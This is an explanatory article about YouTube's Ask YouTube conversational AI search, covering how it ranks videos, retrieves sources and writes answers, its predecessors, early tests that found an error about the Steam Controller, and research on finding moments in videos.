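# Ask YouTube: Google's conversational AI search for video

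## How YouTube search works and what a generated answer adds

Ask YouTube is a YouTube search mode that answers questions typed in ordinary language with a page of video clips and AI-written text. Viewers can ask follow-up questions. Google began testing it with paying subscribers in the United States in April 2026, and by early December signed-in US viewers could use it on computers, televisions and phones.

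On 12 October, McNeal (2026) reported in *YouTube's chat-style search lands on mobile* that Ask YouTube had reached phones, the last platform to get it, but that supervised children's accounts and the separate YouTube Kids app still lacked it. A day later, Romero (2026) reported in *YouTube's contextual AI search rolls out to all users* that viewers no longer needed YouTube Premium to use it. YouTube Premium is the site's paid subscription, which removes advertisements, allows offline and background play, and includes music listening through the YouTube Music app. Its members also get early access to trial features through youtube.com/new, where they can switch individual experiments on and off. Ask YouTube began there and was later released, though YouTube warns members that some experiments never go live.

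### Two tools with one name

Two tools are now called Ask YouTube. Ask YouTube search starts from the search bar, before the viewer has picked anything to watch. Ask on the watch page, the page or screen where a single video plays, mainly answers questions about the video being played. YouTube offers the watch-page tool in more than 40 languages and well over 100 countries and territories, though only on select videos. Ask YouTube search is available only in the United States so far.

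The two overlap somewhat in what they can answer. The watch-page tool also draws on the web and the rest of YouTube, and one of its suggested prompts asks for related content. When the tool reached television sets in March 2026, YouTube (2026) gave the sample question "What are other popular videos from this creator?", which a viewer could also type into a search bar.

The shared name has already caused confusion in the press. *YouTube rolls out AI search chatbot to all US users* (Hutchinson, 2026) dated the first tests of the search to 2023, but YouTube was testing the watch-page tool that year. On 30 November, *Ask YouTube now lets you catch up on live streams* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that Ask YouTube was expanding to select live streams. This expansion also applied to the watch-page tool, although the article introduced it by mentioning October's release in the search bar.

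### How YouTube ranks a list of videos

People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to YouTube, or about 82 years of footage a day. That is too much to browse, so a viewer who wants something in particular types a few words, called a keyword query, into the search bar. YouTube returns a list of videos, each with a thumbnail (a small still picture), a title and the channel's name. The list can include long-form (ordinary) videos and Shorts, which are short and vertical.

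Ranking software orders the list. YouTube says it prioritizes relevance, engagement and quality. It gives no formula, but says the importance of each may vary with the type of search.

Relevance is how well a video matches the query. YouTube estimates it from the video's title, description, tags (keywords the uploader attaches) and content.

YouTube uses engagement from earlier viewers to rank results, including how long people watch a particular video after a particular query. If many people who search for "Big Sur camping" open the same video and keep watching, YouTube treats that as a sign that the video suits the query, even if its title is vague. But watch time doesn't measure whether viewers learned what they came for, which matters when they have a practical question. A video that doesn't name the campsite until the twelfth minute may score well because people keep watching to find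 out.

By YouTube's description, quality depends more on the channel than on the single video. The software looks for signals of which channels show expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness on a topic. A travel channel with an excellent record can still get an opening time wrong, and none of the three elements checks individual statements. This does limited harm in a ranked list, because the viewer watches the source and can judge it. The lack of checking matters more when software takes statements out of videos and repeats them in its own text.

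Two viewers who type the same words may see different results, because YouTube may also consider a viewer's search and watch history if they have left it on. YouTube says it does not accept payment for better placement in organic (unpaid) results or favor videos that Google owns.

This kind of ranking mostly selects whole videos. Finding the right ninety seconds inside a video takes more detailed information, some of which creators supply. A title describes the whole video, while chapters divide its timeline into labeled parts. A twenty-minute travel film, for example, might have a chapter called "Monterey" that begins at minute six. In July 2026, YouTube published an FAQ about Ask YouTube search, which PPC Land (2026) reported in detail. It advised creators to add "clear video chapters and descriptive titles", saying these help YouTube's systems match segments of a video to viewers' questions.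 PPC Land inferred that the search depends at least partly on chapter markers and title text, and the inference seems sound.

A transcript is the written record of what people say in a video. When it is timed phrase by phrase, software can search the speech like a document and find a remark that no title or chapter mentions. But if a presenter holds a map up to the camera, or shows how to tie a knot without describing it, the transcript contains little or nothing of use. Google has started to address this for the watch-page tool. *Google To Bring New Video Understanding Tech To Ask YouTube* (Southern, 2026) reported in September on a system that inspects frames and audio as well as transcripts.

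### Retrieving sources, then writing from them

With a ranked list, users have to watch the videos to find the answer. Writing out an answer requires a different kind of software, a large language model, which is an AI system that has learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text, and often from images and sound too. Given a prompt, it generates a reply piece by piece, producing a likely next word or part of a word at each step based on everything that came before. Google calls its models of this type Gemini.

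On its own, such a model can use only what it learned in training, so it has no information about a road that closed last week. Its sentences can also be fluent but false. Google acknowledged in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an explainer for the public, that its model might in rare cases "confidently present information that is inaccurate". This fault is usually called hallucination.

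The common remedy is to retrieve sources before writing the answer, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. In a guide for website owners, Google describes how this works in web search. The ordinary ranking systems first retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages from Google's index of the web. The AI system then reviews the information on those pages and uses it to write a response. Links to supporting pages appear alongside so that readers can check the response. For a complicated question, the system may run several related searches at once, which Google calls query fan-out.

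An answer made this way can go wrong at either stage. The retrieval may bring back poor material, especially on subjects with little good material, which Google calls "data voids". The model may also misinterpret a reliable source or miss its context. According to Google's 2025 explainer, the wording of a question can also change the answer. For example, asking why an iguana is a good pet may produce a different response from asking why it isn't. Retrieval makes errors less likely, and easier to catch if the reader follows the links.

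Google wrote these descriptions for web search, and Ask YouTube may work differently, but YouTube's description of its own feature fits the same pattern. The search draws on "real-time information from the web and YouTube content", and YouTube says a response loads more slowly than ordinary results because those sources have to be analyzed. A web page is already text, whereas a video has to be converted into text, or another form that a model can process, before it can support a written sentence. Chapters and transcripts therefore matter more on YouTube than their small place on the screen suggests.

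### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google had already built two products of this kind into its web search, and Ask YouTube search resembles one of them closely.

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google places above ordinary web results. They appear automatically when Google's systems judge that a summary is likely to add something. Google designed them to give the gist of a subject, with links for further reading. They may not appear for breaking news, where what is accurate can change by the minute.

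AI Mode is a separate, conversational way to search. A person chooses to enter it, asks a question that might otherwise have taken several searches, and receives a longer generated response with links. Google's *AI features and your website* recommends it for questions that call for further exploration, reasoning or complex comparisons. Follow-up questions keep the context of earlier ones, so someone who has asked for a comparison of cats and dogs can then ask "Which one lives longer?" Google warned in 2025 that AI Mode can lose context after several follow-ups, or carry it into a question that the person meant to be separate. Google also said that the two products would probably give different responses and links for the same query, since AI Mode used more advanced models and different techniques.

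Google has since connected AI Overviews to AI Mode. With the change announced in *Just ask anything*, a person can type a follow-up question under an AI Overview and move straight into an AI Mode conversation. In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. These figures count people who used each product, whether or not they preferred it to a list of links.

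Ask YouTube search is the counterpart of AI Mode in that the viewer selects it, gets a whole generated page and can ask follow-up questions. YouTube is also testing something closer to an AI Overview. *YouTube's new search feature takes a page from Google Search* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a limited US test in October that places a preview of an Ask YouTube answer above the ordinary results on a computer, for queries such as "how do I get marks off painted walls?" Viewers in that test see the generated text without choosing it and scroll past it to reach the list of videos.

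### One road trip, searched two ways

YouTube has promoted the feature since April with one example in particular, a three-day road trip from San Francisco to Santa Barbara.

With a keyword search, the viewer first has to turn the plan into search terms, perhaps "San Francisco Santa Barbara road trip". YouTube returns a list of thumbnails, and the viewer has to "hope the third or fourth video actually helps" (Android Authority, 2026). One video may cover the coast well but spread the trip over a week, and another may follow the route in the opposite direction. The viewer skips through each video for the useful parts, notes the stops, works out which ones fit into the same day, and then searches again for somewhere to eat.

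A generated page is meant to do the planning as well. Schwartz's *YouTube testing new search experience, Ask YouTube* quotes the company's promise of a "structured, step-by-step itinerary instead of a list of videos". The page combines long-form videos, Shorts and text with local tips and stops along the way. On a computer, a clip plays when the viewer rests the cursor on it, starting at the moment the system matched to the question. The viewer can then ask "where can I find good coffee?" and get suggestions along the same route without explaining the trip again.

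The saving in time could be considerable, but a generated page gives the viewer few signs of the alternatives. Videos that the viewer passes over in a ranked list remain visible further down, whereas a stop that the retrieval stage missed doesn't appear on the generated page at all. Combining sources can also create errors that no single video contains. Three creators may each describe a morning accurately, but if one travelled in summer and another had no children in the car, a day that combines their mornings may be too long to drive. YouTube itself tells people to check important information in more than one place and to ask several versions of a question.

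The approach suits some searches much better than others. YouTube's other examples include teaching a child to ride a bike, comparing noise-canceling headphones for travel and, in its May announcement (YouTube, 2026), finding creators' reviews of "cozy games to play before bedtime". PPC Land pointed out that none of the July examples, which included the road trip, closely matches the title of a single video. Someone looking for a particular song or a favorite channel's newest upload needs no help with planning and gains little from a page of text. YouTube has said that standard search will stay, and viewers can return to it from an Ask YouTube result by clicking "All".

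A keyword search can help the road-tripper only if they open a video, but a generated itinerary can be useful to someone who reads it, watches a few seconds of a clip and leaves. Each featured video appears with its title and channel name, so the reader can see who made it. But many of the people who make videos depend on views for income through the YouTube Partner Program, which gives eligible channels a share of advertising and subscription revenue. Some 3 million channels now earn money through the program.

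## 2023 to early 2026: the Ask button and the AI clip carousel that was withdrawn

YouTube tried two other kinds of AI answer before it tested Ask YouTube search. The Ask button, under the video on the watch page, began as a small experiment. In 2025, YouTube added a carousel of AI-chosen clips to search results and withdrew it within months.

### The Ask button under the video

YouTube announced the Ask button on 6 November 2023 in *Testing new experimental generative AI features* (2023), alongside an experiment that sorted the comments under long videos into themes. Tapping the button, which appeared beneath certain videos, opened a chat while the video kept playing. Viewers could type a question about the video or pick a suggested one. The tool also recommended related videos and offered quizzes for some academic videos. Only a small number of people could use it at first, but YouTube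 planned to let US Premium members with Android devices join within weeks.

Some of the first replies to the announcement were hostile. "I just want videos," one user wrote that December. There were only a handful of them, too few to represent YouTube's audience.

In September 2024, YouTube began opening the tool to all US Premium members with Android devices, on long-form videos in English. It suggested that viewers could ask for a shopping list or help doubling the recipe while watching a cooking video, or ask about the song and artist while watching a dance trend. A good cooking video contains most of the information needed to answer such questions, but a dance clip may not name the song, so the tool has to find that information elsewhere. Engadget, in *YouTube is bringing the Gemini-powered 'Ask' button to TVs*, called the tool essentially a Gemini chatbot "trained on each video's content".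 YouTube's help page instead suggests that the tool uses general models that look up material when a viewer asks a question.

YouTube widened access in stages during 2025. In January, Google said the tool was coming to more regions and platforms for Premium members, and in June YouTube extended it to some US viewers without Premium. *YouTube launches on-screen AI chat that explains videos in real time* (Gülen, 2025) reported the general release on 12 November. Adults in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and India could use the button in English with or without Premium, according to My Mobile India's *YouTube Introduces Gemini-Powered 'Ask' Button for Instant Video Related Answers*. Because of this staged release, some accounts date the tool to 2023 and others, including YouTube's own, to 2025. By YouTube's count, more than 20 million people used the button in December 2025.

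YouTube brought the tool to television last. In February 2026, it began testing it on smart TVs, game consoles and streaming devices with what it called "a small group of users", as Schoon reported in *YouTube tests 'conversational AI' on TV apps*. Viewers could speak into the remote control and ask, for example, "What ingredients are they using for this recipe?" At the time, the tool was available in English, Hindi, Spanish, Portuguese and Korean, in select regions.

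The television release followed on 31 March. YouTube said that people had been using the tool to break down moments in podcasts and to learn about a city's landmarks while watching travel videos. It also suggested that television viewers planning a trip to Japan could ask "How to navigate Tokyo's public transport easily?", an example that 9to5Google quoted in *YouTube's conversational 'Ask' button is rolling out to TV apps* (2026). Someone could ask that without having a particular video in mind, but they had to open a video before they could use the button.

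YouTube also has a homepage tool called "Ask for videos any way you like", which viewers can use before choosing a video. It is available in English on computers in the United States to signed-in viewers who keep their watch history on. A viewer might type "Find me videos to help me relax at night" and get a new set of recommendations. The tool uses generative AI to interpret the request, but it returns only videos, with no written answer.

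### The clip carousel of 2025

YouTube first put AI-selected clips into its search results in April 2025. The clips were short extracts from videos that matched the search, shown in a carousel, a row of items that a person can swipe or tap through. Only a small number of US Premium members could see the carousel, and only for some searches in English. According to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Tests AI Overviews In Search Results*, it could appear for product searches, such as "best noise cancelling headphones", and for searches about places, such as "museums to visit in San Francisco".

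Much of the press called the carousel YouTube's version of AI Overviews. The comparison was loose at this stage. MacRumors' own *YouTube Tests AI Overviews in Search Results* (2025) pointed out that the AI picked out clips and did not summarize them. The article also noted a likely problem for creators, since the clips played in the results and viewers might find what they needed without opening the video.

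A larger test began on 26 June 2025, and this time the carousel included AI-written text. YouTube said Premium members in the United States could try it on searches about shopping, travel or things to do in a specific place. BetaNews, in *Google Expands its AI Overviews to YouTube App, Starting with U.S. Premium*, described the group as small and randomly selected from members who had opted in. The carousel worked only in English and only in the iPhone and Android apps. The test was due to end on 30 July.

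YouTube's example was a search for "best beaches in Hawaii". A panel that filled most of the phone's screen appeared above the ordinary results. At the top played a large clip, which BetaNews reported was the one the AI had judged to be the best answer. Smaller thumbnails below it showed the next-best clips, which could come from other videos or from another moment in the same one. Each clip had an AI-generated headline and summary, and the clips played automatically in order, according to Thurrott's *YouTube is Testing AI-Powered Carousels in Search Results*. A viewer could watch a snorkeling spot from one creator and then a volcanic beach from another without touching the phone.

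Tapping a clip opened the full video at the point the viewer had reached, as Android Authority explained in *YouTube has a new trick to help you find what you're looking for faster* (2025). Viewers could not like the video, comment on it or subscribe to the channel until they opened the full video. A reviewer at Make Tech Easier called this "the big problem with the AI results". Most of the reviewer's searches never produced the carousel, and entering the same search several times might bring it up only once.

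On 11 August, Android Authority reported in *YouTube is expanding its powerful new search feature to more Premium users* (2025) that YouTube was expanding the carousel test to more US Premium members and extending it until 20 August. The other limits, including those on country, language and device, stayed the same.

### Two accounts of the same experiment

The carousel did not get a wider release. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *How YouTube is navigating an AI tightrope*, a July 2026 article for the news site Semafor, that it expanded in August "and then quietly vanished".

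Albergotti described the experiment in quite a different tone from YouTube's. In June 2025, YouTube had presented the carousel as a way to discover more videos "by creators across YouTube", with enough clips and descriptions to help someone plan a day out. Albergotti wrote that the AI chose segments of videos and "stitched them into slideshows". He said the results depended on the information in the videos rather than on a viewer's habits or favorite creators, and that the experiment was controversial because this pushed the creators into the background.

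Both accounts fit what reviewers saw in 2025. "Slideshow" fairly describes clips that play one after another without a tap. The clips remained separate and each one led to its source, though "stitched" could suggest that the AI edited them into a single new film. Albergotti also reported that YouTube has now ruled out merging clips into one AI-generated answer video.

YouTube dropped the carousel because "people just didn't like it," Emily Moxley, its vice president of product management, told Albergotti. She said that viewers want to hear from creators and that YouTube cannot replace the stories and information creators supply.

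This is the company's own explanation, given about a year later, and YouTube published no data with it. BetaNews had reported that engineers would study watch time and feedback once the test ended, so YouTube probably has figures that would show how viewers responded. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how many people disliked the carousel or why. Some may have missed the creators, as Moxley suggested. Others may have disliked clips that started on their own, a panel that covered the results they were looking for, or a feature that appeared for one search but not the next. The testers were paying subscribers who had signed up to try it, so they may not have been typical of YouTube's viewers.

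Albergotti concluded more broadly that people increasingly crave "authentic, human experiences" as the world becomes more automated. The carousel is weak evidence for that, since the footage came from creators' own videos and the AI only chose the extracts and wrote the captions. YouTube does not seem to have retreated from AI afterward, either. The Ask YouTube search it began testing in April 2026 put more generated text on the page, with a summary at the top and videos as its sources, as Search Engine Journal noted in *Google Tests 'Ask YouTube' Conversational Search Experiment* (2026).

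Viewers started Ask YouTube search by pressing a button, whereas the carousel appeared automatically above ordinary results, at least for people who had joined the test. If people disliked the carousel because they hadn't requested it, the button would have helped. But YouTube may not have drawn that conclusion, because the search preview it began testing in October 2026 also appears without being requested.

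### Where the idea for Ask YouTube search came from

The new search grew out of youtube.com/learning, which Albergotti described as a collection of curated content that works as a kind of virtual classroom. Some users asked it for things other than lessons. Sandie Gong, who leads the Ask YouTube product, told him the learning tool turned out to be good at requests such as "plan me a 7-day trip to San Francisco". Another person asked it how to survive a zombie apocalypse.

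YouTube built a quick prototype that became a hit with its executives. One user, who was afraid of heights, was about to visit the Sphere, a domed entertainment venue in Las Vegas, and typed, "What is it like in section 400 of the Sphere?" The prototype returned a video filmed from that section.

The example shows what video can add to a written answer. A chatbot could tell a nervous visitor that the seats are high up, but a few seconds of film let that person judge how high they feel. Gong made the same comparison, saying that text can describe the place but "you can't see it and feel what it's like to be there". The query is also hard to put into keywords, because the useful video probably doesn't mention the fear of heights behind the question.

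It is still a single success, chosen by the company that makes the product. The Sphere is famous and visitors film it constantly, but a search for the view from the upper seats of a small-town theater might find no footage. Gong did not say how often the prototype failed. Albergotti's article does not date the prototype, so it is unclear whether YouTube started on it before or after giving up on the carousel.

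### The worry that people will search elsewhere

Moxley gave Albergotti a commercial reason to keep working on search. "If we aren't efficient enough, people will do that search elsewhere," she said, adding that they would find the answer in text on the web.

In 2025, some observers thought YouTube's main rival was TikTok, the short-video app. Tubefilter's *AI overviews changed Google Search. Now they're coming to YouTube* (2025) interpreted the carousel as an attempt to make YouTube's results more like TikTok's, though it added that TikTok's growth as a search tool had since slowed. By 2026, Gong was comparing YouTube with chatbots. Google's own web search is another alternative, and its AI answers already refer to YouTube often.

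Semrush, an Adobe company that sells tools for tracking how brands appear in search, published a study in June 2026 of 126 million US prompts, collected from January to April across ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews. AI Overviews mentioned YouTube more than any other brand, with 35.2 million mentions to second-placed Reddit's 15.2 million, according to PPC Land (2026). YouTube also came first in AI Mode, with 6.4 million.

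In this study, a mention means only that the answer names the brand, so a reply about the price of YouTube Premium would presumably count even if it drew on no video. Semrush separately counted citations, where an answer uses a brand's site as a source, and YouTube also ranked first in AI Overviews by that count. The mention figures are totals, not rates, so the gap between 35.2 million and 6.4 million doesn't show that AI Overviews mention YouTube at a higher rate than AI Mode does. Neither measure counts how many people went on to watch a video.

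PPC Land described Ask YouTube search as the reverse of this arrangement. In web search, Google's AI answers draw on YouTube. Ask YouTube search generates the answer on YouTube itself and competes for questions that people might otherwise have typed into Google. Since Google owns both, a viewer who leaves YouTube for an AI Overview is still using a Google product, unlike one who leaves for TikTok or ChatGPT.

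## April 2026: what Premium subscribers were given to test

Ask YouTube search debuted on 27 April 2026 (McNeal, 2026, *YouTube's chat-style search experiment is coming to mobile devices*), and most of the early press reports appeared that day or the next. The test was open only to YouTube Premium subscribers in the United States who were aged 18 or over and searching in English on a desktop computer. It was due to end on 8 June, according to MediaPost's *Google Tests 'Ask YouTube' AI Search* (2026).

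Premium subscribers had to switch on the new search at youtube.com/new, a program that YouTube also calls YouTube Labs. MacRumors' *YouTube Tests AI-Powered 'Ask YouTube' Conversational Search Feature* listed two other experiments running there at the time. One added AI-generated details to radio and mixes in the YouTube Music app, and the other gave creators tips on their Shorts before they published them.

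Testers could still get the ordinary results from the same search bar, so YouTube could see how often they chose the new search over the old one. YouTube could not learn this from the 2025 carousel. MediaPost reported that advertisers could not target Ask YouTube questions during the test, but thought they might eventually be able to target whole questions instead of keywords.

### From the search bar to the follow-up box

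After a member opted in, an "Ask YouTube" button appeared in the search bar. Clicking in the bar brought up suggested prompts. Jay Peters, a senior reporter at the technology news site The Verge, turned on the feature and published the most detailed early account of it. OODA Loop's *Google is testing AI chatbot search for YouTube*, which reprints the start of that account, includes two of the prompts he saw, "funny baby elephant playing clips" and "summary of the rules of volleyball". MacRumors found others, including "how to make a traditional French omelet" and "plan a living room redesign using thrifted items".

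Some of the suggestions suit a mixed page of text and video much better than others. Someone who wants to watch a baby elephant play has little use for a written summary, while the rules of volleyball fit into a few paragraphs. The omelet suggestion needs both, because text can list the ingredients and video can show how firm the eggs should look before folding.

Testers could also press the button with the search box empty, which opened a full page with more suggestions and a larger box for a question. According to The Keyword's walkthrough of screenshots, an "Ask YouTube" option also appeared among the usual search suggestions when a person typed a conversational query into the ordinary search bar.

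After the tester submitted a question, the screen stayed mostly blank for a few seconds, with a loading icon, then filled with text and video. The version Search Engine Journal showed opened with a generated title, a subheading and a summary paragraph, followed by one prominent embedded video set to start at the relevant section. The citations, related long-form videos and Shorts appeared further down.

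At the end of the page, the tester found more suggested prompts and a text box. Thurrott's *YouTube Starts Testing “Ask YouTube” Feature With Premium Users in the US* describes the box as floating over the results and accepting either a follow-up or a new search. Testers could also ask for a particular tone or style in the prompt, according to YouTube's help page.

YouTube warned testers that "quality and accuracy may vary" and asked them to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, adding a reason if they wished. Testers who gave a thumbs-down could also report a legal problem with the answer.

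### Three searches about Apollo 11

Peters began with one of YouTube's own suggestions, "short history of the Apollo 11 moon landing". The answer opened with a summary of the mission and a bulleted list of milestones, including the landing date and Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon. A video from the channel The Life Guide appeared below, set to start at its section on launch day. The galleries that followed had headings such as "From Launch to Splashdown" and "Historic Footage and Behind-the-Scenes", and a row of Shorts appeared under "Moments on the Surface". The Decoder's *Google's "Ask YouTube" turns video search into a conversation* and Android Authority's *YouTube is testing a chat-style search that cuts the scrolling* (2026) both repeat the main parts of this result.

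The headings were an improvement on a ranked list, which would have mixed documentaries, archive film and short clips. A viewer who wanted the original footage could go straight to it. The reason The Life Guide had the most prominent place was less clear. Search Engine Journal pointed out that YouTube had not published how it chose the main video.

It was also hard to tell where the text came from. Peters assumed that YouTube had taken it from the videos on the page. Gagan Ghotra, in a post of 28 April that SQ Magazine reproduced, noted that the answers cited only YouTube videos. But according to a version of YouTube's help page published after the test began, the search also draws on information from the web. If the April version did too, some sentences may have been based on web pages that the answer didn't cite, and a reader trying to confirm a date could watch every linked clip without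 hearing it mentioned.

For a second search, Peters clicked a suggested follow-up, "Who were the Apollo 11 astronauts". The new page had a somewhat different layout, with a grid of background information on Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins. The software evidently adjusts the format to the question to some extent.

Peters wrote that another suggestion was, "perhaps worryingly", "Apollo 11 conspiracy theories". This search returned a typical list of YouTube results with no generated answer. Engadget wrote in *YouTube is testing an AI search mode* that "some queries" had returned a list in The Verge's test, but Peters described only this one.

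Peters did not learn why the search returned a list of videos instead of answering a question that YouTube itself had suggested. YouTube may withhold generated text on subjects where false claims are common, which would be a sensible precaution, since a neat summary of conspiracy theories could lend them some credibility. The system may instead have found too little reliable material, or the request may have failed. A list leaves the viewer with whichever videos rank highest and no text explaining that the landings took place.

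### The Steam Controller error

Peters knew the subject of the next test, the Steam Controller, much better. The games company Valve has used that name for two gamepads, an older model that it discontinued and a new one. Peters had published a review of the new one that day.

For the question "What is the Steam Controller", Ask YouTube returned an overview, Valve's video about the new controller, several long reviews and a row of Shorts headed "Quick Hands-On Reviews". Two of the Shorts came from The Verge.

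Peters judged the answer mostly right but found one false statement, that the old, discontinued Steam Controller had no joysticks. It has one. The Keyword describes the mistake in the same way. The error would not have misled anyone about the new model's controls, but it could have misled someone deciding whether to upgrade or to buy the old model second-hand.

Peters did not trace the sentence to a source. A reviewer may have said the old controller lacked the two sticks that players expect, and the model may have dropped the word "two" when it condensed the remark. Or a reviewer may have made the mistake and the model repeated it. A reader can't tell which happened without finding the relevant clip.

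User ratings are unlikely to catch many errors like this, because they mostly measure whether people like an answer. A tester who had never held the old controller would have no reason to press thumbs-down, and might well press thumbs-up if the answer was clear and well organized.

Engadget, Android Authority, The Decoder and The Keyword then all reported the same mistaken sentence from the same search, though their coverage could give the impression that several outlets had found separate faults. Stuff (2026) called the feature "a pretty bizarre idea" for YouTube while acknowledging that it had not tried it.

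### Reactions to an AI model, and a table

Matt Southern of Search Engine Journal tested Ask YouTube on reactions to Claude Opus 4.7, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic. This subject suits YouTube well. The results page was titled "User Reactions to Claude Opus 4.7" and included a summary paragraph and a video set to start at a related section.

A video of someone giving an opinion is direct evidence for a question about opinions. The title still overstated what such a page can show. People who make videos about a new AI model are a small and unusual part of its users, and those with strong views probably have more reason to record them. An accurate summary of their reactions may therefore misrepresent what most users think.

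Southern then typed, "how does it compare to GPT 5.5", referring to a model from OpenAI. The software used the earlier exchange to identify what "it" meant, and its reply included a table comparing the two models, with links to the source videos.

The table condensed material that would otherwise have taken a long time to collect. Its links also let readers check it, which many written comparisons don't. Checking would be slow, however, because readers can find a figure on a web page at a glance but have to play a video, even if it starts near the right moment. Two reviewers may also have tested the models on different tasks, and putting their findings side by side can make them look more comparable than they are. Southern's article shows what the table looked like but doesn't report whether its contents were correct.

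### How much six searches can show

Peters and Southern described six searches between them. Five produced generated pages and one produced an ordinary list.

The trials were few, but they are enough to show that Ask YouTube could keep track of a subject from one question to the next, change its layout to fit a request, and put a false statement on an otherwise accurate page. It did not always generate an answer.

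The five generated pages give almost no information about how often errors occurred. One contained a known error. If the five were a random sample and the other four were flawless, the usual 95% confidence interval (the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with the result) would run from about 0.5% to 72% of pages. That range is too wide to help readers decide how far to trust the feature.

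The sample wasn't random, either. All three Apollo searches came from YouTube's suggestions, and a company has reason to suggest questions that its product handles well, although the conspiracy search shows that YouTube didn't always manage this. Both testers were technology journalists, and two of the three subjects were technology products. Neither reported asking the same question twice to see whether the answer changed.

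The one known error was about the controller, which Peters had just reviewed. Someone who knew less about it would probably have missed the error, and the other pages may have contained mistakes that nobody knew enough to notice.

Neither reporter described asking for the example YouTube used most, a road trip from San Francisco to Santa Barbara. The Keyword's screenshots show an itinerary with organized sections, images and material from videos, but testing one properly would require checking the opening hours and driving times, or making the trip.

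### Past the planned end date

Many people who read about the experiment disliked it. One commenter on the MacRumors article called it an interface "asked for by no one", and another reader wrote, "I go to YouTube to watch videos not talk to an LLM." These readers may not have used the feature, and people who comment on technology news are no more representative than two reporters.

In one of the more popular comments, a reader joked about telling Ask YouTube to "filter out AI slop videos" (low-quality videos made with AI) and seeing the results shrink to about ten. Ordinary keywords are poorly suited to such an instruction. A conversational search could at least interpret it, but to follow it, YouTube would also have to recognize which videos to exclude. The request would have made a good test, but neither Peters nor Southern tried anything similar.

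YouTube seems to have leaned toward a wider release from the beginning. Its April announcement, which Schwartz quoted, said the company was working on access for people without Premium. In May, with the test still running, YouTube said it planned to release the search broadly. Android Authority treated the outcome as open, saying YouTube might release the search more widely if Premium users kept using it despite bad answers, but would probably abandon it, as it had other experiments, if they didn't.

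Ask YouTube remained available after 8 June. On 6 July, YouTube opened it to signed-in US viewers aged 13 and over who searched in English on a computer, according to TechWyse's *YouTube Expands Ask YouTube Conversational Search to All Signed-In U.S. Desktop Users*. Premium testers had been using it on computers since April, though Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *YouTube launches desktop version of Ask YouTube*, could suggest that it was new there. When YouTube began bringing it to phones in August, McNeal still called it an experiment.

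## May 2026: the public announcement and how an answer is assembled

Google presented Ask YouTube on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference, while the Premium test was still running. Pichai said that YouTube had a lot of great videos but that "sometimes it's hard to know where to start". He promised that the new search would find the videos that best matched a user's interest and jump to the most relevant part. In the example, the parent of a three-year-old who could already ride a balance bike, which has no pedals, asked how to teach the child to ride a bike with pedals.

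Pichai promised a broad US release "this summer". YouTube said the same day that it planned to bring the search to all YouTube users "soon". Google partly kept the first promise by releasing the search on computers in July, but the phone release did not come until October, and viewers outside the United States still did not have it in early December.

The press described the product in slightly different ways. Fortune (2026) called it a conversational tool that answers questions "using specific moments from YouTube videos". Engadget's *Ask YouTube compiles video answers to your questions* likened it to AI Mode "but all in video", with small text summaries to help viewers judge whether a video would address their question. If the summaries only help people choose what to watch, mistakes in them matter less than they did in the April tests, where the text answered questions by itself.

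Neither Pichai nor YouTube explained in May how the search worked. The fullest account came at the end of July, in Albergotti's article based on interviews with two of YouTube's product leaders. He wrote that the feature breaks a complex question into simpler ones and "fans them out across YouTube's existing search systems". It then organizes the results and takes the viewer straight to the moment that answers the question, while the AI writes only the "connective tissue".

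That description of a complicated process is short. Google's explanations of AI Mode and recent research on video search show in more detail how a system like this can work, but YouTube may have built its own differently.

### Splitting the question

The parent's question contains several smaller ones. A keyword search would try to match all of it at once, and few videos have a title that covers the child's age, the balance bike and the move to pedals. Ask YouTube might instead run searches like these, which are illustrative, since Google has not published any real ones:

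- balance bike to pedal bike
- what size pedal bike for a 3 year old
- how to teach a toddler to pedal
- teaching a child to use bike brakes

The software has to keep the useful details when it splits the question. A search for "how to teach a child to ride a bike" would bring back many lessons on balancing, which this child can already do.

In web search, Google calls the technique query fan-out. When it introduced AI Mode in the United Kingdom, Google said the system breaks a question into subtopics and issues "a multitude of queries simultaneously". Early users were asking questions two or three times as long as traditional searches. Sandie Gong of YouTube told Albergotti that YouTube was also getting more complex queries, including more about learning and how to do things, though she gave no figures.

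Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, said in an interview covered by Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode* that a large language model interprets the question and produces the related searches. AI Mode can also use live data from sources such as Google Finance and the Shopping Graph, Google's database of products. Nikola Todorovic, who works on Google Search, explained on a company podcast that the system retrieves results for each smaller query and then combines them into one answer. Search Engine Journal concluded from this that Google adds a layer of retrieval on top of its traditional ranking, rather than just rewording the original question.

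Ask YouTube probably works much like AI Mode, given Albergotti's description and Google's ownership of both products. It is less clear whether they share any software. AI Mode sends its searches to Google's web index and other data, but Albergotti mentioned only YouTube's search systems.

Splitting the question may also help YouTube rank the results. Hardly anyone will have typed the parent's exact question before, so YouTube has almost no record of which videos people kept watching after searching for it. Many people have probably searched for the right size of a child's bike, which would give YouTube more viewing data for ranking those results. YouTube has not given this as a reason for splitting questions, but the advantage seems likely if the smaller searches go through the existing ranking software.

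### Finding the right moment

Suppose the best answer is ninety seconds long and begins six minutes into a video about children's bikes. Researchers call the task of finding it video corpus moment retrieval. Given a written description and a collection of videos, the system must return the right video and the start and end times of the right moment. Two research groups outside Google published systems for this in November 2026.

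Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval*, describe a system called Relay that works in three stages.

The first stage is a quick search. Relay takes two frames from every second of video and uses an AI model to turn each frame, and the query, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Frames and words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Each video's score is the similarity between the query and its best-matching frame:

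score(query, video) = highest similarity between the query and any frame in the video

Some videos score well for almost every query. Footage of a child cycling through a park might match all four of the searches above even though it doesn't teach riding. To correct for this, Relay averages each video's 20 highest scores across all the queries it is handling, then subtracts three quarters of that average from the video's score as a penalty.

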